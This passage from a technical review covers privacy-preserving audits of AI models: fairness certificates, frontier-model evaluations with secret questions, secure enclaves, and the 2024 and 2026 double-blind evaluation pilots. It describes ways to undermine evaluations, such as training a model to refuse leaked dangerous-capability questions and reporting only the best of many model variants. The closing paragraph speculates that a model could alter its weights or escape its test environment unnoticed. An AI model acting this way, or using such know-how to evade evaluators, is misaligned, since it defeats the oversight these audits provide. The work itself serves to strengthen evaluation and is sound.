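Repeated attempts weaken a certificate even when each audit uses a fresh sample. If each audit has a 0.1% chance of passing a bad model, a provider that submits 100 bad models has up to a 10% chance of having at least one pass. The auditor should therefore account for the number of attempts when setting its error rate, and publish failures as well as passes.

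Using artificial cases would take far fewer resources. Couteau and colleagues describe an audit in which the parties first fix the model, the fairness measures and a program that generates applicants. A later lottery draw determines which applicants the program generates, so nobody can prepare for them. The provider runs its model on these cases once, and any number of auditors can check the results. For a new model, the parties wait for another draw.

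However, the certificate then covers only the artificial population. Suppose the probability of any event differs by at most τ between the artificial and the real population. An overall rate, such as the share of all applicants approved, can then differ by at most τ as well. But the rate within a group can differ by as much as

2τ / (β − τ)

where β is the group's share of the artificial population. With τ = 0.005, this comes to about 2.5 points for a group that makes up 40% of the population. For a group of 1% it comes to 200 points, which is no limit at all. Someone also has to establish τ, and that may take a large sample of real people.

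### Is this the model that makes the decisions?

Applicants and auditors can check later decisions against the commitment. In the strictest arrangement, the lender sends each applicant a proof that the committed model made the decision. Franzese and colleagues put the time for each proof at 5.9 seconds for a neural network with 62,000 parameters and 535 seconds for one with 42.5 million. A lender with a small scoring model could easily produce these proofs. Proofs for a million decisions by the larger network would take about 17 years of computing, compared with the 115 days the researchers estimate for OATH.

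OATH checks randomly chosen decisions after the lender has made them, so each applicant waits only about 0.23 seconds, regardless of the model's size. In that time, the applicant signs the application and the lender signs the decision. If a record later fails a check, the signatures show who altered it. The lender cannot predict which decisions the auditor will pick, so it has to use the certified model for nearly all of them.

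If the lender certified its model on an unusual set of applicants, OATH's later audit will reveal the difference, but only after the lender has turned people down.

Random checks are harder with language models because the same model can produce slightly different numbers each time it runs, so a small mismatch is not evidence of cheating. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that tolerates such differences. The provider commits to a reference version of its model. For each response to a user, it also records and commits to the scores the model gave to possible next words. The auditor sends requests like any other user and reveals its identity only after it has a response. The provider must then prove how far the recorded scores are from those of the reference model.

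Guo and colleagues set the threshold so that an honest response would raise an alarm less than once in 100,000 times, according to their estimate. The test then caught 42% to 99% of responses from a smaller substitute model, depending on the model and the task. When the provider ran the right model at lower precision to save money, the test caught as few as 1.3%. Suppose the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test catches 1% of those. Each check then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the provider, and the number of checks needed for a 95% chance is

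ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 3,000

Keeping the records slows the service by 1% or less. Producing the evidence takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original response, which is affordable for 3,000 requests among millions. (In the prototype, secure hardware vouches for this calculation in place of a zero-knowledge proof.)

The method assumes that the provider can't distinguish the auditor from other users. It is also designed to catch providers that cut costs on a large share of their traffic, but discrimination can affect far fewer requests. If a provider used a worse model only for a group that sends 1% of requests, the same formula would require about 30,000 checks.

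When a model's weights are public, the auditor can run its own copy and compare that copy's responses with the provider's, without the provider's help. *API-TAIL* (2026) identifies occasional substitution as the hard case here too, since a provider that swaps the model on a few requests saves money and leaves most responses unchanged. The auditor must also allow for honest providers that run the same model with different settings. This method doesn't work for a lender's secret model.

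### When the applicants or the model change

A certificate can become outdated even if the lender never changes its model. Suppose the model approves 60% of northern applicants and 20% of southern ones, and that at the time of the audit 60% of applicants in both group A and group B live in the north. Both groups then have an approval rate of 44%, and the lender deserves its certificate. A few years later, 75% of applicants in group A live in the north, but only 37.5% of those in group B do. The same model now approves 50% of group A and 35% of group B. Every proof that the lender is using the certified model would still be valid.

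There is good evidence from medicine that a model's fairness can change over time. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied 1.74 million operations at hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained models on data from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then measured how well the models worked for Black and white patients, and for women and men, in every quarter from 2014 to 2023. Some of the gaps between groups changed over that period, and the researchers concluded that a single assessment during development cannot assure fairness.

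Updating the models did not reliably help. The researchers' software adjusted a model when its predicted risks no longer matched the outcomes for patients as a whole. If a gap had changed, the adjustment sometimes returned it to its earlier size and sometimes made it worse. If a gap had been stable, the adjustment could widen it, narrow it or leave it unchanged. A provider therefore can't assume that a certified model is still fair after an update that improves its overall performance.

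After each update, the old commitment also no longer matches the model, so the provider has to commit to the new model and the auditor has to draw a new sample. Over the ten years, the software adjusted the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

Even a national hospital system would struggle to provide enough patients for all these certificates. Davis and colleagues' data include about 40,000 operations per quarter, but only about 3,700 on women. At that rate, it takes more than five months to reach the 6,640 women needed to measure a gap to within 5 points. In 2020, when the pandemic disrupted the usual pattern of surgery, the software adjusted the readmission model twice.

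## Which secrets have to be kept in a frontier model evaluation?

In a frontier evaluation, an outside body, the evaluator, tests a frontier model for dangerous abilities and behaviour, often before its provider releases it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model as a frontier model if its performance is at most a year behind the best. A lender's model answers one kind of question, but the models behind ChatGPT and Claude can hold a conversation, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer, so the evaluator has to look for many different abilities.

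*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes several kinds of test. Some measure whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack. In others, evaluators look for tendencies such as deception and sabotage, or try to get around the model's safeguards. Uplift studies measure how much the model helps people with a harmful task. The evaluators include independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

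### Using a model without receiving it

A provider could send the evaluator the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but the evaluator could pass them on or lose control of them. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) recommends that providers keep a model on their own servers and let others use it through a controlled interface. OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example. Approved users sent it prompts and received its responses through an application programming interface (API). Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. For instance, a provider that wants to prevent medical diagnosis could leave medical texts out of the training data or refuse access to users who request it for that purpose. Modification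 and reproduction controls stop users from retraining the model to remove such limits, or from building their own version without them.

Withholding part of a model's code is a poor substitute. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users couldn't use the model as released, but those who found replacement code online could use it without restriction.

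In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published studies and interviewed AI researchers to find out how much access outside researchers need. Many evaluations at the time required only prompts and responses, preferably after some extra training of the model for the task. Research on how models work internally required much more, including the ability to read and change values inside the model as it runs. The interviewees thought methods from this research would be especially valuable for evaluations if they matured.

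The paper by Trask and colleagues that uses a letter to illustrate input and output privacy also sets out a broader idea, structured transparency. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, fixed in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it, and what they may do with the knowledge. For example, a bomb-sniffing dog tells the guards whether a bag is safe and nothing else about its contents. A driving licence works less well as proof of age. A barman only needs to know that a customer is old enough, but he also sees the customer's other details, because a date of birth cut out of the card would prove nothing. Trask and colleagues call this the bundling problem. An evaluator who receives a model's weights to find out whether it can help with a cyberattack likewise receives far more than the answer.

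Shevlane distinguishes structured transparency, which governs what people know about a model, from structured access, which governs what they can do with it. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) combines the two for outside tests of frontier models. The provider would prove which version of the model the evaluator tested and that the evaluator's code ran unaltered. For especially sensitive models, several parties would have to approve each use.

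However, ordinary structured access protects only the provider. Shevlane considers it an advantage that the provider can monitor how people use the model and block those who break the rules, but a provider that can read every prompt can also copy every test question.

### Secrets on both sides

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define this difficulty with sets. The provider M has a private set P_M, which contains everything it knows and wants to keep from the evaluator. The evaluator E has a private set P_E. Each side also needs some information from the other. R_E is what the evaluator needs from the provider, and R_M is what the provider needs from the evaluator. There is a privacy problem if

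P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅

which means that the evaluator needs at least one thing the provider wants to hide. The problem is mutual if P_E ∩ R_M is not empty either. "Information" here includes access to a model or dataset, and also assurances, such as evidence that the other side is following the agreement.

| | Wants to keep secret | Needs from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | weights, architecture, training methods and data, exact model version, details of safeguards | assurance that the evaluator stays within the agreed limits and has good security |
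| Evaluator | test questions, methods and scoring rules | the model's version, a variant without safeguards, probabilities of possible responses, internal values, training data and methods |

Providers keep most of their secrets for commercial reasons, but some would also be dangerous if they leaked. Someone who knows how the safeguards work can get around them more easily, and a stolen model variant without safeguards would help with almost any request. Training data may contain users' private information or expose the provider to copyright claims.

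Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, warn that even limited access can lead to theft. In 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large numbers of automated queries to OpenAI's models to build its own. An attacker can learn more from responses that contain more detail.

The evaluator often needs the information that the provider wants to hide, such as the training data. The provider, by contrast, needs only to know that the evaluator isn't copying the model or using it for a crime. Reading the prompts is the easiest way to check, but if the provider could get this assurance another way, the evaluator could keep its test questions secret.

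Providers can also resolve some conflicts by disclosing narrower information. For example, an evaluator can check whether the public is getting the model that was tested without knowing how the model works. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary ID number. A provider could still put the old ID on a new model, but a cryptographic commitment to the weights could prevent this. Narrower information does not help an evaluator who wants to search the training data for harmful material but does not know beforehand what to look for.

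### What happens when the questions leak

Test questions sometimes end up in a model's training data, which researchers call benchmark contamination. The test then partly measures memory. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the questions by itself and has memorised the answers to a random quarter of them. It will score

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 55%

A provider would usually prefer its model to score low on a test for dangerous abilities. If half the questions leaked, the provider could train the model to refuse them. A model able to answer 60% of the questions would then score 30%, but would be just as useful to an attacker who asked something else. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which software recognised an emissions test from signals such as the car's speed and steering, and ran the emission controls properly only during the test. An AI provider would not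 need to detect the test, because it usually knows when an evaluation is taking place and runs the model itself.

Contamination can also happen by accident, since developers train language models on large parts of the internet. GPT-4 impressed researchers in 2023 by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. The drawing is less impressive if the training data included the many TikZ drawings of animals that people had posted online. An evaluator needs to see the training data to tell memory from ability. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that no frontier company appeared to have given evaluators more than a general description of its training data, such as which topics were included or left out. Private set intersection, which finds the entries two lists share, could in principle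 reveal which test questions are in the training data without exposing the rest of the data, but it would miss reworded questions.

Recent evidence shows more clearly how questions can leak than how much leaks raise scores. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to promise that they won't train on evaluation data. Some providers offer certain customers the option of having no prompts recorded, but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether evaluators get this option or could verify it. The creators of ARC-AGI, a well-known reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one. They acknowledge that using a commercial API may expose the questions they send. An evaluator in this position needs new questions for each test, much as the fairness auditor needs a new sample for every certificate,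 but somebody has to write the questions.

Some questions about hacking or weapons need to stay secret because they may contain information that would help an attacker, especially if they come with correct answers. Government evaluators can also draw on classified knowledge, which they may not be allowed to show a company. Secrecy also has commercial value. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, point out that private auditors could make a business of their prompts if companies couldn't copy them.

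Hiding a test from the model's provider also has drawbacks. After METR's predecessor tested an Anthropic model, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that the provider can instead tell evaluators more about the model, even if they then spend time rediscovering things the provider already knows. That is a reasonable way to share expertise, but it doesn't help if the test itself is faulty, since a provider that can't see the questions can't point out a wrong answer key. Their proposal to accredit evaluators might help with faulty tests if the accrediting body could inspect them.

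### How much of the model do evaluators see?

Researchers usually describe access to a model in three levels, to which Brundage and colleagues add a separate category for material outside the model:

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | prompts and responses | finding obvious dangers |
| Grey-box | also some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | more precise measurements and stronger attacks on safeguards |
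| White-box | all internal values and the weights, or full use of them through an interface | looking for hidden abilities and behaviour inside the model |
| Outside-the-box | training data, source code, internal test results, company records | interpreting results and checking the provider's claims |

Papers define black-box access differently. Charnock and colleagues count access to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, as black-box, while Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues also count access to a model variant without safeguards as black-box, while Brundage and colleagues count it as outside-the-box. Someone told only that an evaluator had black-box access therefore can't tell whether the evaluator saw the model's reasoning or tested the model's full abilities.

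Deeper access can let an evaluator see the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers, which reduces the number of queries needed. Suppose a model picks the right option in a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. An evaluator who sees only responses has to ask the question about 84 times to estimate this figure with a standard error of 5 percentage points. One who sees the probabilities can read off the 30% after a single attempt. But the probabilities can also help an attacker work out the model's size and parts of its architecture, so the provider has a real reason to withhold them.

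When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in January 2026, most evaluators had only the access of ordinary users. The deepest arrangements they knew of, with government institutes, METR and Apollo Research, included chains of thought, model variants without safeguards, some internal documents, one staff interview and private assurances from the company. Some evaluators saw only selected examples of the model's reasoning rather than its reasoning on each of their own prompts. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given the British and American government institutes details of their safeguards and several versions of the filters that block dangerous requests.

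According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model, one whose weights are not public. They relied on published information, so they could have missed a confidential arrangement. Researchers have used white-box methods on open models to find harmful behaviour that prompts alone did not reveal.

Evaluators also get little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. And the model may change during the test. Brundage and colleagues list cases where updates invalidated earlier results, and where providers switched to a weaker version without telling the evaluator when their servers were busy.

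Even with complete access to the model, an auditor would miss risks that come from the company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine security, internal use of AI and how managers make safety decisions, which requires records and interviews. The company can give auditors this information without publishing all of it. In one case, METR read the unredacted version of a safety document and could then say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

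### How similar is this to a fairness audit?

| | Fairness audit | Frontier evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Secret needed for the test | group labels | questions, answers and methods |
| Whose it is | the applicants' | the evaluator's, or a government's |
| Who is harmed if it leaks | the applicants | the evaluator, whose test loses its value, and the public if the content is dangerous |
| Secret about the model | the lender's scoring model | weights, architecture, training data and safeguards |
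| Whose it is | the lender's | the provider's |
| Who is harmed if it leaks | the lender | the provider, and the public if someone misuses the model |
| What the parties compute | approvals in each group | the model's responses, then a score |
| How they judge the answer | arithmetic, then a limit such as four-fifths | an answer key or a grader, then a risk threshold |

A fixed multiple-choice test is the closest match. The evaluator lists a 1 for each correct option and a 0 for each incorrect one. A second list has a 1 for each option the model chose and a 0 for the others. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives the number of correct answers. The same calculation counts approvals in group B, and here too the parties can reveal only the total. UK AISI's first trial with secure hardware also used a fixed set of biology questions.

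A lender has already made its decisions, so the parties only have to count them. But nobody knows how a model will respond to a secret question until it runs, so the model has to run inside the protected computation. That step took nearly all the time in PrivFair, which audits a secret model with multiparty computation.

A provider can also misuse a bare score, which undermines the test rather than harming a person. Suppose a provider submits ten equally dangerous versions of a model to a secret test of 400 questions, and each version gets about 60% right. If their errors are unrelated, luck alone will put the lowest score about 4 points below the true figure on average. The provider could release that version and report its score without having seen any of the questions.

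The risk of collusion also differs. In a fairness audit, applicants have to trust two organisations not to combine their shares of the labels. In a frontier evaluation, the provider and the evaluator each have their own secret and good reason to guard it. But an evaluator that depends on the provider for access, and sometimes for money, may be tempted to show the provider the questions or soften the findings. Encryption can't prevent that, and the people at risk, like the applicants in a fairness audit, have no part in the process.

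Grading in secret is harder when the model writes free text. A program can check a multiple-choice answer against a key, but an expert or a second AI model has to judge whether a page of laboratory advice would work. An expert who reads the response learns part of the secret, because a detailed answer usually reveals the question. A second model has to run inside the protected computation too, and its mistakes are then hard to find.

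Tests of agents, meaning models that act through software tools, are harder still. In a hacking test, the model might send a command to a simulated company network, read the result and choose its next step, perhaps hundreds of times. The network is part of the secret test and needs the same protection as the questions. Both secrets could leak through a real internet connection.

Many evaluators also change the test as they go. If a model refuses a request, they rephrase it, and if it shows an unexpected skill, they write new tasks to find the limits of that skill. Multiparty computation and zero-knowledge proofs work best when the parties agree on the calculation beforehand. They also need a clear statement to check at the end, which frontier evaluations often lack. Brundage and colleagues note that organisations disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability and often leave the criteria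 for passing unstated.

Finally, frontier models are much larger than the networks in the PrivFair tests. The largest of those networks had 1.48 million parameters, while GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion, about 118,000 times as many. The PrivFair network also ran once per image, whereas a language model runs once for every word or part of a word it writes, so a one-page answer takes hundreds of runs.

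## Can secure hardware keep the model and the test secret from each other's owners?

A secure enclave is a part of a computer whose memory the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Two parties can each send an encrypted secret into it. The processor decrypts both inside the enclave, runs the model on the unencrypted data and releases only the agreed result. This avoids most of the extra work that makes multiparty computation slow, but both parties have to trust the company that made the chip, and often the company that runs the machine.

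### How an enclave shows what it is running

Cloud customers use enclaves to protect their work from the cloud company. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, name two dangers for such a customer. The cloud company could read the data, or it could run a different program and send back false results. An enclave deals with both as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private signing key. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature comes from a genuine chip.
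2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. It destroys this key when the enclave stops.
3. As the software loads, each layer computes a hash of the next one before handing over to it, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. These hashes make up the enclave's measurement. If anyone changes a line of the code, the measurement changes too.
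4. The enclave creates another pair of keys for receiving data. A party that wants to use the enclave sends it a random number, and the chip signs a report containing the measurement, the random number and the enclave's new public key. This signed report is called an attestation.
5. The party checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one it expects.
6. If everything matches, the party encrypts its data for the enclave and sends them.

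The random number prevents the operator from presenting a report it obtained before changing the software. The public key in the report makes sure that the data go to the enclave that produced the report, not to another machine.

A measurement is only a long number, so the party also needs to know which software it stands for. Publishing the source code is not always enough, because two people who compile the same code can get slightly different files with different hashes. A reproducible build always produces the same file from the same source code, so anyone can rebuild the software and compare hashes. A single honest person who gets a different result can expose a substitution.

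Outsiders can't rebuild the lowest layers, such as the processor's firmware, because Intel and AMD keep that code secret. Trask and colleagues point out that the parties have to trust the manufacturer's signature anyway. All users of a chip also get the same firmware, which makes it hard to attack a particular user.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tried to fool these checks. They ran an AI agent in an enclave together with a publicly available safety filter, then tampered with the filter's code, the attestation or the agent's reply. Verification exposed all 210 attempts. However, an attestation shows only which program ran, not how well it works. One of the filters tested recognised only 54% of unsafe content, and the attestation was still valid when that filter missed something.

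### Two owners and one enclave

Suppose a research centre holds the group labels of the lender's 1,000 applicants, and the lender wants to keep its model secret. They agree on a short program that runs the model on every application and releases only the numbers of applicants and approvals in each group. Each party checks the attestation and sends its secret to the enclave. The lender learns no labels, and the centre learns nothing about the model beyond the counts. Whichever party starts the enclave can switch it off but has no other special powers.

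This works only if both parties have read the program. An enclave can produce a valid attestation even if its program prints all the labels, or if it allows an administrator to log in and change the code after the check. PySyft, the software that Trask and colleagues used, therefore runs code only after both parties have approved it.

In a frontier evaluation, the code itself may be secret, since it can reveal the model's architecture or the evaluator's methods. Trask and colleagues propose restricting what hidden code can do. A model's code consists largely of simple, publicly known operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that cannot send anything over a network. The provider can black out the sensitive parts of its code and let the evaluator read the rest. A program verifies that the hidden parts call only operations on an agreed list. The evaluator can hide parts of its own code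 in the same way.

A suitable list is harder to draw up for the evaluator, because its code is meant to send a result out of the enclave. A dishonest evaluator could hide information about the model in the score. A 12-digit score can carry about 40 bits, while one rounded to a whole percentage carries fewer than 7. Forty bits is far too little to hold billions of weights, but it is plenty for the number of layers and their size. The provider therefore also needs limits on how precise the results are and how often the evaluator can run the test.

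### From loan applications to language models

Park, Kim and Lim (2022), in *Fairness Audit of Machine Learning Models with Confidential Computing*, proposed using enclaves for fairness audits because multiparty computation was slow and, in systems such as *Blind Justice*, protected only the group labels. In their design, the regulator runs two enclaves. One collects encrypted test data, including labels, from the people or organisations that own the data. The other obtains the model's decisions on these cases, calculates the disparity and issues a certificate if the model passes. The lender's model runs in a third enclave, and the lender discloses only that enclave's hash and the decisions.

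People who later apply for a loan can ask the lender's enclave for the certificate and check that it belongs to the software handling their application. This would expose a lender that switches models after the audit, but only if someone checks. It does not protect against false labels in the test data, a danger that Park and colleagues analyse separately.

They describe the added computation as small. But their system uses only ordinary processors, and they do not address side-channel attacks, in which someone infers a secret from indirect signs such as how long a calculation takes.

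*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to language models. The provider sends its encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor sends its encrypted questions and code. The code runs in a sandbox, which limits what it can affect, and produces a single overall score. The enclave then signs and publishes a statement linking this score to hashes of the model, questions and code. When the model later answers users from another enclave, each answer can come with a signature showing that the audited model produced it.

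Their prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in an Amazon enclave without a GPU, the kind of chip that usually runs such models. To make the model fit, they stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. They used 500 prompts from each of three tests: the multiple-choice exam MMLU, a summarisation task, and ToxicChat, which they used to look for toxic replies. Speed and price are given per token, which is a word or part of a word.

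| | Processor with enclave | Processor without enclave | GPU without enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4 bits | 4 bits | 16 bits |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct MMLU answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary quality (BERT score) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The model ran only about 10% slower in the enclave than on the same number of processor cores without one. The enclave more than doubled the price, mainly because it needed a larger machine. Most of the remaining cost came from running without a GPU. By Schnabl and colleagues' prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. They report 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the processor without an enclave. A thousand 500-token answers would take more than three days in the enclave, compared with about 41 minutes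 on the GPU.

Compressing the weights also made the model worse at MMLU. The protocol allows a provider to audit the compressed version and then offer users the full one, with proof that the compressed version was made from it. The proof would be valid, but the score would be for the weaker model, so a test for dangerous abilities would make the full model look safer than it is.

### The 2024 pilot

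In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe what they believe was the first practical test of a GPU enclave for an AI evaluation involving two organisations. OpenMined, the non-profit that develops PySyft, ran the test in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI (then the AI Safety Institute). They used Nvidia's H100, the first GPU to support enclaves.

Both sides used public substitutes for their secrets. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions and answers, stood in for the institute's confidential data. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud, and services run by Microsoft and Nvidia checked the attestation.

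Each organisation also provided a mock version of its secret material in the same format. A researcher could use the mock versions to write and try out the evaluation code without seeing the model or the questions. After both organisations had reviewed and approved the code, the enclave received the real files, ran the test and shut down.

With everyone on one call, agreeing on the evaluation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the result took 71 seconds of this, and people spent most of the time preparing and approving the computation. (Beers and Toner report only that the run took less than two hours.) Participants found the technical detail difficult and wanted something as simple as the lock icon that shows a web connection is secure.

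The pilot did not hide everything that a real evaluation would need to hide. The outside researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture, and Anthropic could read the evaluation code. Five questions are also far too few to measure a model's knowledge of biology, though that was not the pilot's aim.

### The 2026 double-blind evaluation

On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had used secret questions to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's proprietary models. In a double-blind evaluation, the provider does not see the questions and the evaluator does not see the model's weights. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* outlines the two evaluations.

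The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran the first evaluation with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and they covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second with its own prompts, meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

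The enclave was a machine in Google's cloud with an Intel processor and one H100 GPU. Google sent the weights to it over an encrypted connection, and the evaluators sent their prompts the same way. According to OpenMined, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

AVERI's staff decrypted the responses to their prompts and judged them outside the enclave. Because the graders already know the questions, this avoids the problem of grading free text in secret. The evaluator also sees far more of the model's behaviour than a score alone would show, though no more than an ordinary user who sent the same prompts.

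Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the technical report by Trask and colleagues for the findings, but the report gives no scores, so the public can't tell how the model did on either set of prompts. It also gives no measured running times. Its figure of less than 5% for the enclave's overhead comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not from the pilot. Schnabl and colleagues, by contrast, expected a finished version of their system to have an overhead of about five times even with suitable GPUs.

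The pilot does show that a large AI company will load a proprietary model into such a system and that a benchmark's owner will entrust it with unused questions. This step was missing in 2024, and it took a lot of work by lawyers, engineers and security staff. However, the report of this success is not independent. Staff from Google, OpenMined, AVERI, MLCommons and Singapore's institute wrote it together, and its first author is affiliated with both Google and OpenMined.

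The arrangement could also discourage a provider from testing many versions of a model and publicising only the best result. Trask and colleagues mention a company that tried 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and published the top scorer. In an enclave, each evaluation needs the evaluator's approval, so the evaluator knows how many versions it has tested and could publish the number.

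### How much did the evaluators have to trust Google?

Trask and colleagues are open about where the pilot fell short of their design:

| | In the design | In the 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Code that runs the model | the evaluator can read it, or it uses only listed operations | some of it was neither readable nor restricted to the list |
| Enclave's operating system | anyone can rebuild it and get the same hash | Google publishes the source and the expected hashes, but outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds |
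| Check of the attestation | each party does its own | the parties relied on Google's service |

The first gap arose because Google's code for running Gemini uses proprietary operations, and rewriting it with public ones would have taken too much engineering work. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement. But without the list, no technical measure guaranteed that the hidden code couldn't copy the prompts. The model communicated with the other software through a channel for programs on the same machine, so it may not have needed a network connection. Whether it could have opened one depends on the rest of the system.

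The operating system should have blocked any such connection, but the second gap applies here. The operating system's builds include private signing keys, so an outsider who compiles the public source gets a different file. Someone outside Google has validated the build process, but evaluators could not confirm the result themselves.

The third gap affects the check that is meant to reveal the other problems. Google's service signed and verified the report of what software was running, so if it gave a false answer, an evaluator relying on it could unknowingly approve the wrong software.

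Trask and colleagues say that the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer would have to collude to break an enclave's security. This is a strong assurance for a bank that rents machines from Google, because neither Google nor Intel has much to gain from reading the bank's files. In the pilot, however, the cloud provider also owned the model, so it was the one party with an obvious reason to want the questions.

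If the enclave had been in a cloud run by an unrelated company, Google would have needed help from both that company and the chip maker to get at the prompts. In its own cloud, Google would have needed help only from the chip maker. With the three gaps, it might not have needed even that, since hidden code, Google's operating system and Google's checking service could in principle have been enough together.

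The evaluators therefore took the greater risk. Google's weights stayed in its own data centre, on a system that Google had largely built and checked. The evaluators sent their unused questions into that system and had to take much of it on trust.

None of this suggests that Google looked at the prompts. It had let outsiders examine much of the system, and getting caught would have been embarrassing and damaging. The pilot also offers protection against accidental contamination, because the enclave should leave no readable copy of the prompts that could end up in training data. Such accidents may well be a bigger problem than spying. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked benchmark questions.

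An evaluator that needs protection against a dishonest provider should ask for more, such as checking the attestation itself and running the enclave in somebody else's cloud, as in 2024. A provider would find the second request harder to accept, because its weights would leave its own buildings and it too would have to rely on the enclave.

### What if someone can reach the machine?

According to SecurityWeek, research published in 2025 showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat current Intel and AMD enclaves and the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs. Anyone who relies on an enclave therefore has to trust whoever controls the machine.

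The manufacturers do not dispute the research but consider such attacks outside the scope of their products. Intel (2025) said that the latest findings did not change its position. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD had no plans for a fix and that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack outside research.

Both OpenMined pilots used the affected kinds of hardware. This weakens the claim about collusion, because a cloud company has physical access to its own machines and might not need the chip maker's help. Trask and colleagues' 2026 report does not discuss the research, and states that a cloud provider could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory.

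Schnabl and colleagues point out that an auditor could run the same test on enclaves from different manufacturers and compare the results. A false score would then stand out unless all the enclaves had failed in the same way. But every enclave would hold both the model and the questions, so a single broken one would be enough to leak both, and each added enclave increases that risk.

Better physical security would help keep both the model and the test secret. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, mentions enclosures that prevent tampering or at least record it. Some participants also wanted open hardware designs that outsiders could inspect for weaknesses. For now, the evaluator and the provider could agree on a data centre that neither controls and have guards or inspectors from both sides watch the machine. That would be awkward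 for routine tests but might be worthwhile for a few very sensitive ones.

### Larger models and more evaluators

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fitted on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters needs 1,000 gigabytes for its weights even at one byte per parameter, so it would take at least 13 such GPUs, and more in practice because running the model also takes memory. The weights of some frontier models take up several terabytes. According to the AViD account, current enclave systems are typically impractical for models of this size.

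With several machines, the parties have to check each machine's attestation and encrypt the connections between the machines. Otherwise, the operator could add a machine of its own to the group and receive part of the model or the test. According to the 2024 report, even if nobody can read the messages between GPUs, their timing could reveal how the provider has divided up the model, and so part of its architecture. Trask and colleagues plan to try groups of machines next. They also want to develop a way for evaluators to write tests without learning the model's architecture.

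They also suggest that enclaves could make tests of very capable models safer. They speculate that if a model tried to change its weights or break out of its test environment, the software would no longer match the attestation and the machine would stop at once. Their own warning about administrators makes this doubtful. If an administrator can change the code after the check, a model might be able to as well, and the earlier attestation would not reveal the change. Another mechanism would have to keep monitoring the software and stop the machine if it changed.

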